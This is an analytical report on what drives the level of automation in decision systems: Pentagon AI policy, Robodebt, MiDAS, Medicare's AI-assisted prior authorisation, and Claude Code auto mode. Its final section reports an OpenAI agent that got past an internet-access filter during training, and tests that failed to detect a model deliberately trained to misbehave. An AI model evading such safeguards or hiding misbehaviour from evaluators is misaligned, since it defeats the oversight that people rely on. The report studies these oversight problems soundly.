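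Testing also can't supply all the evidence, because the top technology readiness levels require proof from real operation. A system can reach those levels only if a force uses it before it is mature. If soldiers use a system early and developers fix it within days, it may become reliable sooner than one that spends years in a laboratory. AI models also improve so quickly that a force with an 18-month approval process would always be using an 18-month-old model, which might well make more mistakes than the newer one it was still testing.

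These are good arguments for moving fast with some systems, but they are weaker as a general rule because the relative risks of delay and accidents vary by use. An extra year of testing might be wasted on a program that drafts supply orders but might prevent a massacre if the program selects targets. According to the memo, the US already leads its adversaries in military AI. A leader can still be overtaken, but it has less to lose from a month's delay than a force that is behind. Learning from use also requires someone to watch what the system does and record its errors.

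The arguments also concern how quickly a force adopts AI, which need not determine how much it automates. A command could give its analysts every new model within 30 days and still have a person approve every strike. The need for speed would be a reason to remove that person only under jamming, fast attacks or similar pressure.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The "any lawful use" clause soon led to a conflict over reliability. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first company to put frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, on the department's classified networks. The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, according to Anthropic's court petition, and in September it insisted that Claude be available for all lawful uses. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on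 supply chain label* reports that the company agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take people out of the loop entirely and automate both selecting and engaging targets. He wrote that such weapons may one day prove critical to national defence, but that today's frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He also thought they would need oversight and guardrails that don't yet exist. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on reliability, but that the department had not accepted.

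Amodei's claim was about the technology's maturity, and he left room to change his mind as it improved. He gave no error rates, so readers had to trust the company. The claim also covers only frontier models like Claude. The Russian drone appears to have used a small vision program trained on a few kinds of object, and its reliability has to be judged separately.

Amodei wrote that the department had threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the safeguards. He called these threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. The next day, President Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Hegseth determined on 3 March that Claude posed a "significant supply chain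 risk", and the department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

The department's reasons concerned control over Claude and had little to do with whether it could pick targets reliably. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the department feared that a supplier able to train restrictions into a model could cause a critical defence system to fail to act when needed. Claude had already refused some tasks that government users requested. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that no private company would insert its opinions into the chain of command.

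That worry is reasonable up to a point. A commander needs to know before a battle what a system will do, and an unexpected refusal can be as dangerous as an unexpected attack. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the department. But a commander can plan around a known limit written into a contract. The department's demand leaves the buyer alone to decide whether a system is reliable, so it matters a great deal whether the buyer has the staff and the tests to make that decision.

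The courts have split over the two designations. On 27 August, a federal judge in California set aside one under a statute that requires sabotage or subversion by an adversary. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1 under a broader statute that covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to guard against threats such as foreign sabotage, and that the ruling would let the department treat a contractor as a security threat for refusing its terms. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. Contractors should treat the exclusion as binding unless the appeals court's decision changes, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

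The dispute also adds rivalry between suppliers to rivalry between states. Amodei said that the department would contract only with companies that agreed to any lawful use of their models. A company that judges its model too unreliable for a weapon can refuse, but if a competitor accepts, the first company loses its contract and the weapon may end up just as automated.

### What the GAO found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has looked at the department's capacity to check its own systems. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, reviews how the department applies its "Responsible AI" policy, a set of principles and six tenets on matters such as governance, testing and trust. The department reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, and GAO examined ten, including automatic target recognition and agentic AI.

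EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports the main results of a survey in which the GAO asked ten parts of the department about one project each. Six respondents had identified risks in operational use and four had not. Seven expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment, while three didn't know whether there would be any. Four said that no requirements for their project matched the Responsible AI tenets. Nine, however, had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to.

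The answers about risk are easy to misread, because a team may have identified a risk through proper testing or found none because it didn't look. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, because the case for early use depends on learning from what happens after deployment. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the review, also reports an Air Force complaint that suppliers' proprietary models came with too little information about their data, algorithms or characteristics. With so little information, a buyer would struggle to judge reliability for itself.

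The GAO warned that the survey's ten cases can't represent the whole department. The respondents described their own projects, some at an early stage, and the tenets come from a memo and are not binding rules, as the review's director, Alissa Czyz, explained in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The reported answers include neither error rates nor levels of automation. The survey ran from June to August 2025, so Hegseth's memo of January 2026 can't have affected the answers.

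The division that supports Responsible AI across the department had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were still unfinished in April 2026. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The department agreed to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing needs, but had done neither by 22 October.

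Individual services do much of the checking, so three people are not responsible for all 378 systems. Still, the restructuring put the central AI office, which includes the division, under the under secretary for research and engineering. Hegseth's memo assigns the same under secretary to set up the Barrier Removal Board. The official who oversees the people promoting careful testing therefore also has the job of removing requirements that slow deployment.

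## How do cost, caseload and convenience raise the level of automation?

Civilian organisations rarely face an enemy that can act within seconds, but they pay for every minute an official spends on a case. Taking a person out of the decision can save a government money, help an agency that has more claims than its staff can handle, and relieve a programmer who is tired of clicking "approve".

### Robodebt and the search for savings

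Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit falls as earnings rise. In 2015 the Minister for Social Services put forward a budget measure to recover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, the Department of Human Services developed the plan, which relied heavily on *income averaging*. Information Age reports that the department divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 to get a fortnightly figure, and automatically raised a debt if this differed from what the person had reported.

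Suppose a student earns A$1,300 a fortnight for ten fortnights, then claims benefit for the other 16 fortnights of the year, correctly reporting no earnings. The software spreads her yearly income of A$13,000 evenly across all 26 fortnights, which gives A$500 each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 (a simplified rule), she appears to have been overpaid A$175 in each of the 16 fortnights on benefit. The department bills her for A$2,800 that she doesn't owe.

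If she had earned A$500 every fortnight and hidden it, the debt would be real, but her tax record would show the same A$13,000. The yearly total alone therefore can't show whether the debt is real. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, explained on Austaxpolicy that averaging assumed stable earnings all year. Stable earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, especially students, whose academic year doesn't coincide with the tax year.

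Officials used to check mismatched records by hand and could ask the employer for payroll details before raising a debt. This took time, so the department could follow up only some of the mismatches. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the payslips themselves, sometimes from five years earlier, and if they couldn't, the department relied on their averaged income. In the preface to the Commission's report, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, describes a rushed scheme and public servants who went to great lengths to oblige ministers "on a quest for savings".

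An office with a savings target has little reason to bring back human review. Suppose its software flags 100 debts of A$2,000 each, 50 of them false, and 40 of the 50 people wrongly billed pay without disputing the bill. The office collects A$180,000 from those 40 and the 50 people who do owe money. If officials review every case at a cost of A$100 each and find all the false debts, the office collects A$100,000 and spends A$10,000 on review, which halves its savings to A$90,000. Review looks worthwhile only if the office has to count the harm to the people it wrongly bills, or expects to have to repay them.

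The legal magazine LSJ reports that the Department of Social Services said in January and February 2015 that the law would need to change, and that the proposal that reached cabinet didn't disclose the plan to use averaging. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that many tribunal decisions rejected averaging while the scheme was running. The government kept using it until November 2019, by which time about 526,000 people had received debt notices. The Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving one. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the Commission's finding that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

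The scheme's savings were followed by large payouts. In November 2020 the government agreed to repay A$751 million in unlawfully collected debts and add A$112 million in interest, according to a timeline in The Conversation. The Royal Commission's findings then led to an appeal against that settlement. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS News reports about 125,000 registered claimants, which works out to an average of A$3,800 each.

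### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan made a similar mistake at about the same time. In 2013 its Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which could decide without staff involvement that a claimant had committed fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015, and that when the state reviewed some of them, it found that the system had been wrong in 93% of those it checked.

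The state auditor separately found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding affirmed, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Appeals are a skewed sample because innocent people are probably more likely to appeal, but the two figures are close. The auditor also found that the agency had not given accused people proper notice, so they could not appeal in time.

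One cause of the errors was a fault in importing data. Records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* indicate that MiDAS often accused people without having all the information it needed. Another cause was the averaging of claimants' quarterly wages, which also misled staff. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers cases that the computer had identified but in which staff had some involvement. Reviewers had finished 14,454 of these cases and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%. The agency had originally averaged wages in 72% of the overturned cases.

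Cases with staff involvement had about half the error rate of those without it, although the two groups may have differed in other ways. Even with staff involved, nearly half of the fraud accusations were wrong, which is still a terrible error rate. An official who works from the same averaged wages as the computer will tend to repeat its mistake.

Michigan's unemployment agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015. Two years later it was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017). The agency's director wrote that work on a $78 million replacement had begun in 2022 (Dale, 2023).

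Immature AI did not cause the failures in either country. Dividing a year's income by 26 is simple arithmetic, and the software did it correctly. A more capable program would have had the same trouble because the yearly total doesn't contain the fortnightly amounts. Either agency could have tested averaging on a few hundred old cases with known payslips and discovered the problem within weeks. MiDAS's import fault was an ordinary software failure that more testing might well have caught.

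### WISeR and payment for refusals

Prior authorisation means that an insurer must approve a treatment in advance, at the doctor's request, or it won't cover it. Traditional Medicare, the US government's insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, used to require this for only a few services. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. It applies to 13 services, including spinal injections for pain, in six states. Private companies use AI to help review the requests.

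CMS had reasons to want more checks and to automate them. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, one of the 13 services, had risen by nearly 700% in two years. Checking requests by hand also takes a lot of work. AcademyHealth (2026) counts nearly 53 million prior authorisation decisions in 2024 in Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare that private insurers run, or about 145,000 a day. When CMS (2025) announced the pilot, it cited private plans that reported almost instant approvals for services with very clear coverage criteria.

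A company can approve a request without a clinician, but CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal. The stricter rule for refusals makes some sense, since a wrong refusal can leave a patient in pain, while a wrong approval costs Medicare money. If a doctor treats the patient without submitting a request, a clinician must review the claim before Medicare pays.

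The payments, however, favor refusals, since the company is paid for qualifying refusals but not for approvals. For each one, CMS starts from the average Medicare spending on that service in the region, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for quality. Suppose a refusal is worth $100 before the quality adjustment. Records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for them, show that a low quality score cuts payment by only 5–10%, which leaves at least $90. The company loses that money if the provider gets the refusal reversed. If 30% of its doubtful refusals are reversed, each is still worth at least $63 on average, before the cost of reviewing it.

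Some rules limit this incentive. A company gets only one payment per patient for a given service and bears the cost of every resubmission, and CMS can remove it from the pilot for poor performance. These rules should stop a company from refusing everything, but in a borderline case refusing still pays more than approving, and the clinician who makes the final check does so for the same company. That check may also be brief, as some private insurers' reviews have been.

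According to EFF, two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. Companies were supposed to answer within 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days. EFF is a critic of the programme and a litigant, but CMS also confronted four of the six companies over backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials, in letters described in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026). None of this measures the AI's accuracy. CMS's corrective action against Virtix was about lateness, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2026).

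The one hint about what the clinicians add comes from EFF's lawsuit, as reported by Healthcare Dive. Citing the Washington Post, the lawsuit claims that companies in Texas initially approved 62% of requests and that the figure rose to 84% after human review. If so, people approved 22 of every 38 requests that had not passed at first. They may have corrected many bad refusals, or the software may have left anything doubtful for them to decide.

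In Ohio, the launch date led to full automation because the software was not ready. About a month before the start, Innovaccer, the company responsible for that state, told CMS that its software was not fully functional or fully tested. CMS kept the date, so Innovaccer planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready, even though it earned nothing from approvals. It wrote that "auto-affirming is the only path available".

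The pilot has reduced treatment. Researchers from the University of Minnesota and Brown University compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. In the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other services by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Hannah Neprash, one of the researchers, said they can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The comparison also includes the effect of requiring permission at all, so a pilot with only human reviewers might have had a similar result. CMS still plans to add more services, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*.

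### Convenience and AI agents

Users of AI agents can raise the level of automation themselves in the settings, without anyone ordering them to. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally required the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file, which is level 5 of the ten-level scale. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that this kept users from starting a large task and walking away, and many users turned the approval requests off.

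Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks this change using Claude Code sessions and a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that the company's customers had built on its models. The company measured how often users let Claude Code run without any approvals, how often they interrupted it, and how long it worked before stopping.

| Measure in Claude Code | Earlier or newer users | Later or experienced users |
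|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% (more experienced users) |
| Length of the longest 0.1% of turns | Under 25 minutes (autumn 2025) | Over 45 minutes (January 2026) |

The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, so the increase in length came from the most ambitious uses. The increase was smooth, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that users and the product were changing as well as the models.

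Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users come to trust the agent, so they stop approving each step and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. Among the company's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. These figures fit the explanation, although people who reach 750 sessions within a few months are unusually keen and may have trusted the agent from the start. The interruptions are weaker evidence of careful oversight than they first appear, because a user can steer the work well and still miss a dangerous command. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

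The rival explanation is fatigue. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is a better test. Partway through a coding task, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

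The decline looks like fatigue, but trust could contribute to it, since someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts has some reason to expect the next one to be harmless. The command was plainly dangerous, though, so most of the testers who approved it had probably stopped reading. Fatigue can't explain why about 83% missed the command early on, but they may have been careless because they were working in a test environment, with no project of their own to lose. Real users do pay attention to some things, since they reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes. Habit explains better than trust why people's approvals catch so little, although trust is the better explanation for why they let an agent work for longer.

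Anthropic responded by removing most of the prompts. From 14 August, new sessions on several of its plans ran by default in auto mode, in which a separate program checks each action and blocks risky ones. The program blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89%. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so using both checks would have raised the catch rate only to 89.6%.

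These figures come from the vendor, which gains if its agent can work for hours without a person. They also come from programming, where people can test the result and undo many mistakes. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems. It also notes that users may move away from approvals more slowly in fields where checking an agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it. A benefits official faces this problem if the only way to check a suspension is to investigate the claim again.

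### When delay also does harm

A slow human decision can be as harmful as a wrong automatic one, and the same Michigan agency is an example. During the COVID-19 pandemic, lawmakers of both parties urged it to pay claims quickly, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context, reforms* (2023). Bridge Michigan reports that sloppy hiring led to $8.5 billion in improper payments. Yet according to Michigan Capitol Confidential, the agency still had about 800,000 open fraud investigations in December 2022 and had made no payment in nearly 80% of them. Some of those claimants were presumably honest and needed the money for rent. By then, rules in MiDAS, the system behind the false accusations, had helped the agency close most of its investigations.

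An automated system should therefore be compared with the service people actually get, including its delays and mistakes. Medicare's existing checks are also far from perfect. KFF's *Medicare Program Integrity* puts improper payments in traditional Medicare at $34.0 billion in 2026, or 7.3% of the total, although some of these reflect missing documents rather than fraud.

A simple formula includes both kinds of harm:

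harm per case = error rate × harm of an error + weeks of waiting × harm of a week's wait

Suppose officials get 5% of claims wrong and take ten weeks to decide each one, while a program gets 10% wrong and takes one week. If each week of waiting does £20 of harm and each error does £1,000, the officials' service does an average of £250 of harm per claim (£50 from errors and £200 from waiting) and the program does £120 (£100 from errors and £20 from waiting). The program is better, although it makes twice as many mistakes. The officials become the better choice once an error does more than £3,600 of harm, and an error that causes a claimant to lose her flat does far more than that.

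However, a government might cut the ten-week wait to three weeks by hiring and training more officials. Their service would then cost £110 per case and beat the program even when an error does only £1,000 of harm. An agency can therefore make almost any software look good by understaffing the human service it is compared with.

The argument from delay also applies only when someone is waiting for the decision. Patients in pain are waiting for an injection, and delay is likewise an argument for Utah's pilots of AI prescribing. Nobody was waiting for a Robodebt notice about wages from 2011. If the department had taken another year to check the payslips, the government budget would have borne the cost, and the student in the example would never have received a bill.

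## Do the levels in use follow technical readiness or outside pressure?

The documented cases support both explanations. The makers of a system that screens for diabetic eye disease showed that it worked in clinics before US regulators let it operate without a doctor, while Australia's Robodebt scheme billed people using a faulty calculation. The main difference is that a regulator could block the eye system until its makers provided evidence. In other cases neither explanation fits well, because the law or workers' preferences keep a person in charge.

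### Three tests

Organisations seldom say that they automated a decision because of a budget or a deadline, so outsiders have to infer the reason from what the organisation did. The table sets out three tests for doing this. They are new to this report and are not an established method.

| Test | What to expect if readiness sets the level | What to expect if pressure sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Good evidence from the intended use comes before the level rises | The level rises first |
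| Comparison | Organisations with the same tool and similar cases use similar levels | Levels vary with caseload, cost or rivalry |
| Reversal | The level falls when results turn bad | The level stays up until the pressure changes |

Each test can mislead. Someone may have paid for a trial because of outside pressure, two hospitals with the same tool may have different patients, and an agency may drop a failing system because it lost a lawsuit.

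Robodebt fits the pressure column on timing and reversal, since the government kept averaging incomes for years while tribunals rejected the practice. Michigan's MiDAS also fits on timing, but not on reversal, because the state stopped automatic fraud decisions after about two years. The US military memo of January 2026 is harder to place, because it sets deadlines for adopting AI but doesn't specify the automation level of any system.

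### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and eventually cause blindness. Doctors can treat this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, most successfully when they find it early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. IDx-DR, software now sold as LumineticsCore, lets primary-care clinics check for the disease. A staff member photographs the patient's eyes. The software reports whether the pictures are good enough and, without a doctor reading them first, whether they show more than mild disease. If they do, the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist.

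*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary-care sites to test the system. The developers locked the software beforehand so they could not tune it to the trial's patients. The clinics' existing staff took the photographs after four hours of training. Expert photographers also took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes, and an independent reading centre graded them to provide the correct answers.

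The researchers had set targets in advance for sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the system clears. Sensitivity had to exceed 85% and specificity 82.5%. Among the 819 people with complete results, the system flagged 173 of the 198 who had the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%.

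Sensitivity exceeded its target only narrowly, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the target. Another 40 people had no complete grading from the reading centre, and if the system had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. An almost identical system had reached 97% in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to stricter reference images and partly to photographs taken by ordinary clinic staff, a kind of difference that laboratory testing misses.

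The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the medical device IDx-DR in April 2018. The evidence came before this change of automation level, but outsiders had to wait four months to read it. The trial data appeared in print on 28 August, according to the University of Iowa's *FDA's first clearance of AI for autonomous detection of diabetic retinopathy* (2018), and some of the trial's authors had ties to the manufacturer. The permission was also narrow. The FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)* covers only adults with no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy and a single model of camera, and warns patients not to rely on the device to find any other disease.

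IDx-DR automates the analysis and the decision to refer, but not the treatment. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a review of such systems, describes IDx-DR's output as a screening result, not a final diagnosis. A specialist will examine anyone the system wrongly flags, but someone it wrongly clears may go a year without another check. In the trial, 25 of the 581 people it cleared (4.3%) had the disease, though it flagged all 16 people with the most advanced form.

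Outside pressure played a part here as well. Abràmoff and colleagues wanted a system that needed no expert reader because primary-care doctors may not feel able to judge a retina. American clinics also have an outside reason to test more patients, because annual eye tests count towards a national quality measure (*Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity*). These needs made automation attractive, but the maker could not sell the device until the FDA had seen the evidence.

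Other makers have also run prospective trials. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three such studies of the AEYE-DS system in more than 1,200 patients. Several of the researchers work for the system's manufacturer.

### The same tool at different levels

Automated reading did not spread quickly after 2018, which suggests that readiness alone is not enough to raise the level of automation. Eyes On Eyecare (2025) reports that between 2021 and 2023, American providers billed for it in only 3,440 of 154,136 diabetic eye-imaging visits (2.2%). Low payment, about $40 a screening, may be one reason.

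Clinics that adopted IDx-DR have used it in different ways. *Artificial Intelligence Improves Patient Follow-Up in a Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program* (2023) describes a San Francisco Bay Area programme that screened 2,243 adults under three arrangements: human readers, IDx-DR alone, and a two-step combination of both. At Johns Hopkins, some primary-care sites switched to the automated system and others did not. The software and the published trial were the same for all of them, so technical maturity can't explain the differences, although a site's patients, staff and funding might.

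National programmes vary too. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that Singapore uses SELENA+ software for semi-automated triage, with people still doing part of the grading. In Scotland, researchers applied a deep-learning system to 11 years of past screening and estimated that it could cut manual grading to about 44% of episodes while still finding 96.6% of observable disease. These products differ from IDx-DR, which weakens the comparison, but Singapore's arrangement shows that a health service can use automated reading nationwide and still keep human graders.

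In eye screening, unlike in Robodebt, the evidence seems to limit the level of automation, and local costs, staffing and habits determine how far below that limit each clinic stays.

### Mature tools that only advise

Some tools have stayed advisory for decades despite extensive testing. Doctors in England use QRISK, a statistical formula checked against the records of millions of patients, to estimate a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Two patients with the same 12% risk may reasonably make different choices about taking a daily tablet to lower it, and a more accurate formula would not settle which of them is right.

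In American courts, the law limits how far sentencing can be automated. Some judges see a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the score when sentencing but not to let it determine the sentence. That ruling would still apply if COMPAS improved.

Such cases show that maturity is not sufficient for a high level of automation, but they give no evidence on whether organisations wait for maturity before they automate. A supporter of the readiness explanation could also reply that these tools are not fully mature. Years of testing have shown roughly how often risk scores are wrong about individuals, and that error rate is high enough that a cautious court would keep the scores advisory for accuracy reasons alone.

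### Where software developers draw the line

Software developers have unusual freedom to choose their level of automation. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role in their work over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. In total, 448 developers gave 1,535 responses about particular tasks. Three language models sorted each response by the highest level of autonomy the developer would accept, and two researchers who checked a sample largely agreed with the sorting.

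| Level | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| 1 | The developer works without AI |
| 2 | AI suggests, and the developer decides and does the work |
| 3 | AI does the work, which takes effect only if the developer approves it |
| 4 | AI decides and acts unless the developer vetoes it |
| 5 | AI decides and acts alone |

The median response was level 3, and 74% were at or below it. Another 10% accepted level 4 and 16% accepted level 5. Developers would hand over more in testing and security than in writing code, and much less in design, planning, mentoring and communication.

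Choudhuri and colleagues then looked for what predicted where developers drew the line. Developers accepted less AI autonomy for tasks they enjoyed and identified with, and more if they had greater experience with AI or a higher tolerance for risk. The perceived value of a task made no clear difference. Developers who felt accountable for the outcome were less willing to move from level 2 to level 3, where AI starts producing the work, but accountability mattered at no other step. Developers were more willing to move from level 3 to level 4, where approval becomes optional, for mentally demanding tasks and less willing for tasks they identified with.

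Neither technical readiness nor outside pressure easily explains the finding about identity. One developer wanted to keep writing code for enjoyment, which is unrelated to whether the AI is reliable or a rival is ahead. Readiness could explain the effect of experience if experienced users know better what the tools can do, but habit could explain it equally well.

The study can't directly compare the effects of readiness and pressure, because Choudhuri and colleagues asked whether developers think AI should do a task, not whether it can, and did not measure how well any tool worked. The factors they measured explained only about 7% of the variation in responses. Allowing for consistent differences between individual developers raised this to 49%, so the responses depended heavily on the person. All the respondents worked for one company that strongly promotes AI, and they described what they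 would accept, which may differ from what they do under deadline pressure.

### What practitioners expect

For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, from fields including telecoms, cars, defence, banking and government. Nearly all described human approval as the current default, and many expected people to move from approving actions to monitoring them as confidence grows. A consultant on underwater vehicles for the energy industry wanted humans in the loop at first, after which firms could "incrementally release the human", a plan that fits the readiness explanation.

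The same consultant described engineers who extended the autonomy of a $5 million underwater vehicle without first repeating its controlled tests. During a trial in a controlled environment, the vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its emergency shutdown. The engineers had raised the autonomy level before they had evidence that the vehicle was ready, but the controlled setting limited the harm it could do.

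Other interviewees also described AI systems being given authority before they had been proven reliable. A software architect working on driver assistance has a target of one failure per 100 million hours, but said the field lacks the methods to show that an AI system meets it. He thought those methods were two to four steps behind deployment. At a national digital agency, about 94% of development staff used generative AI every day while managers were still writing the policies. The agency partly compensated by never giving the models citizens' raw personal data.

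In defence, one interviewee said that the law, not the technology, determines the human role. His country's law requires a human to be responsible for lethal decisions, so better software would not permit a higher level of automation. He also expected the legal framework to change rapidly in an active conflict. If he is right, outside pressure could remove this requirement and raise the level of automation there without any advance in the technology.

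These are forecasts and recollections from 18 people whom the researchers chose for variety, so they can't show how common any pattern is. Bosch and colleagues use them to propose an "alignment hypothesis" for others to test. It holds that an organisation runs into danger when it gives AI more authority than its testing, data, containment and human oversight can support, and into needless friction when it gives AI less than they can support.

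### AI research inside AI companies

AI companies use their own models to build the next ones, and technical readiness and outside pressure would both predict the rise in automation there. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects what the companies have disclosed. Anthropic estimates that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. "Leads" means that AI agents complete most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct its course and approve the output. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure is rough.

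The models improved over those months, which fits readiness. The companies were also racing each other, which fits pressure. The two are hard to separate because a better model itself increases the pressure to remove people. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. In a session of 100 minutes, that is 20 minutes of work and 80 of waiting. Doubling the model's speed would shorten the session only to 90 minutes, but ending the waits would shorten it to 20. In general, if the machine works for *w* minutes and waits for *h*, removing the waits makes the session

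(*w* + *h*)/*w* = 1 + *h*/*w*

times as fast. With the original model this is 5. With the faster one, *w* falls from 20 to 10 and the gain rises to 9. Each improvement in the model therefore makes the remaining people look more expensive, even to a company with no rivals. The sum exaggerates the gain for a whole project, since a researcher can run several sessions at once and read the output of one while another works.

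The results of the timing test are mixed. There is plenty of evidence that the agents can do more, but much less that they are safe to leave unsupervised. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish Anthropic's production models from one that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which staff review about 50, or one in 2,000. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a test of how many planted faults its human reviewers catch. But people still set the broad direction of research and make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. The companies have therefore kept automation levels lower where a mistake would be most serious.

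Comparing companies is of little use because each reports its own measures, so the remaining test is whether a company ever reduces automation. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Since agents act through tools, this reduced automation, and it was expensive for a company racing its competitors. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

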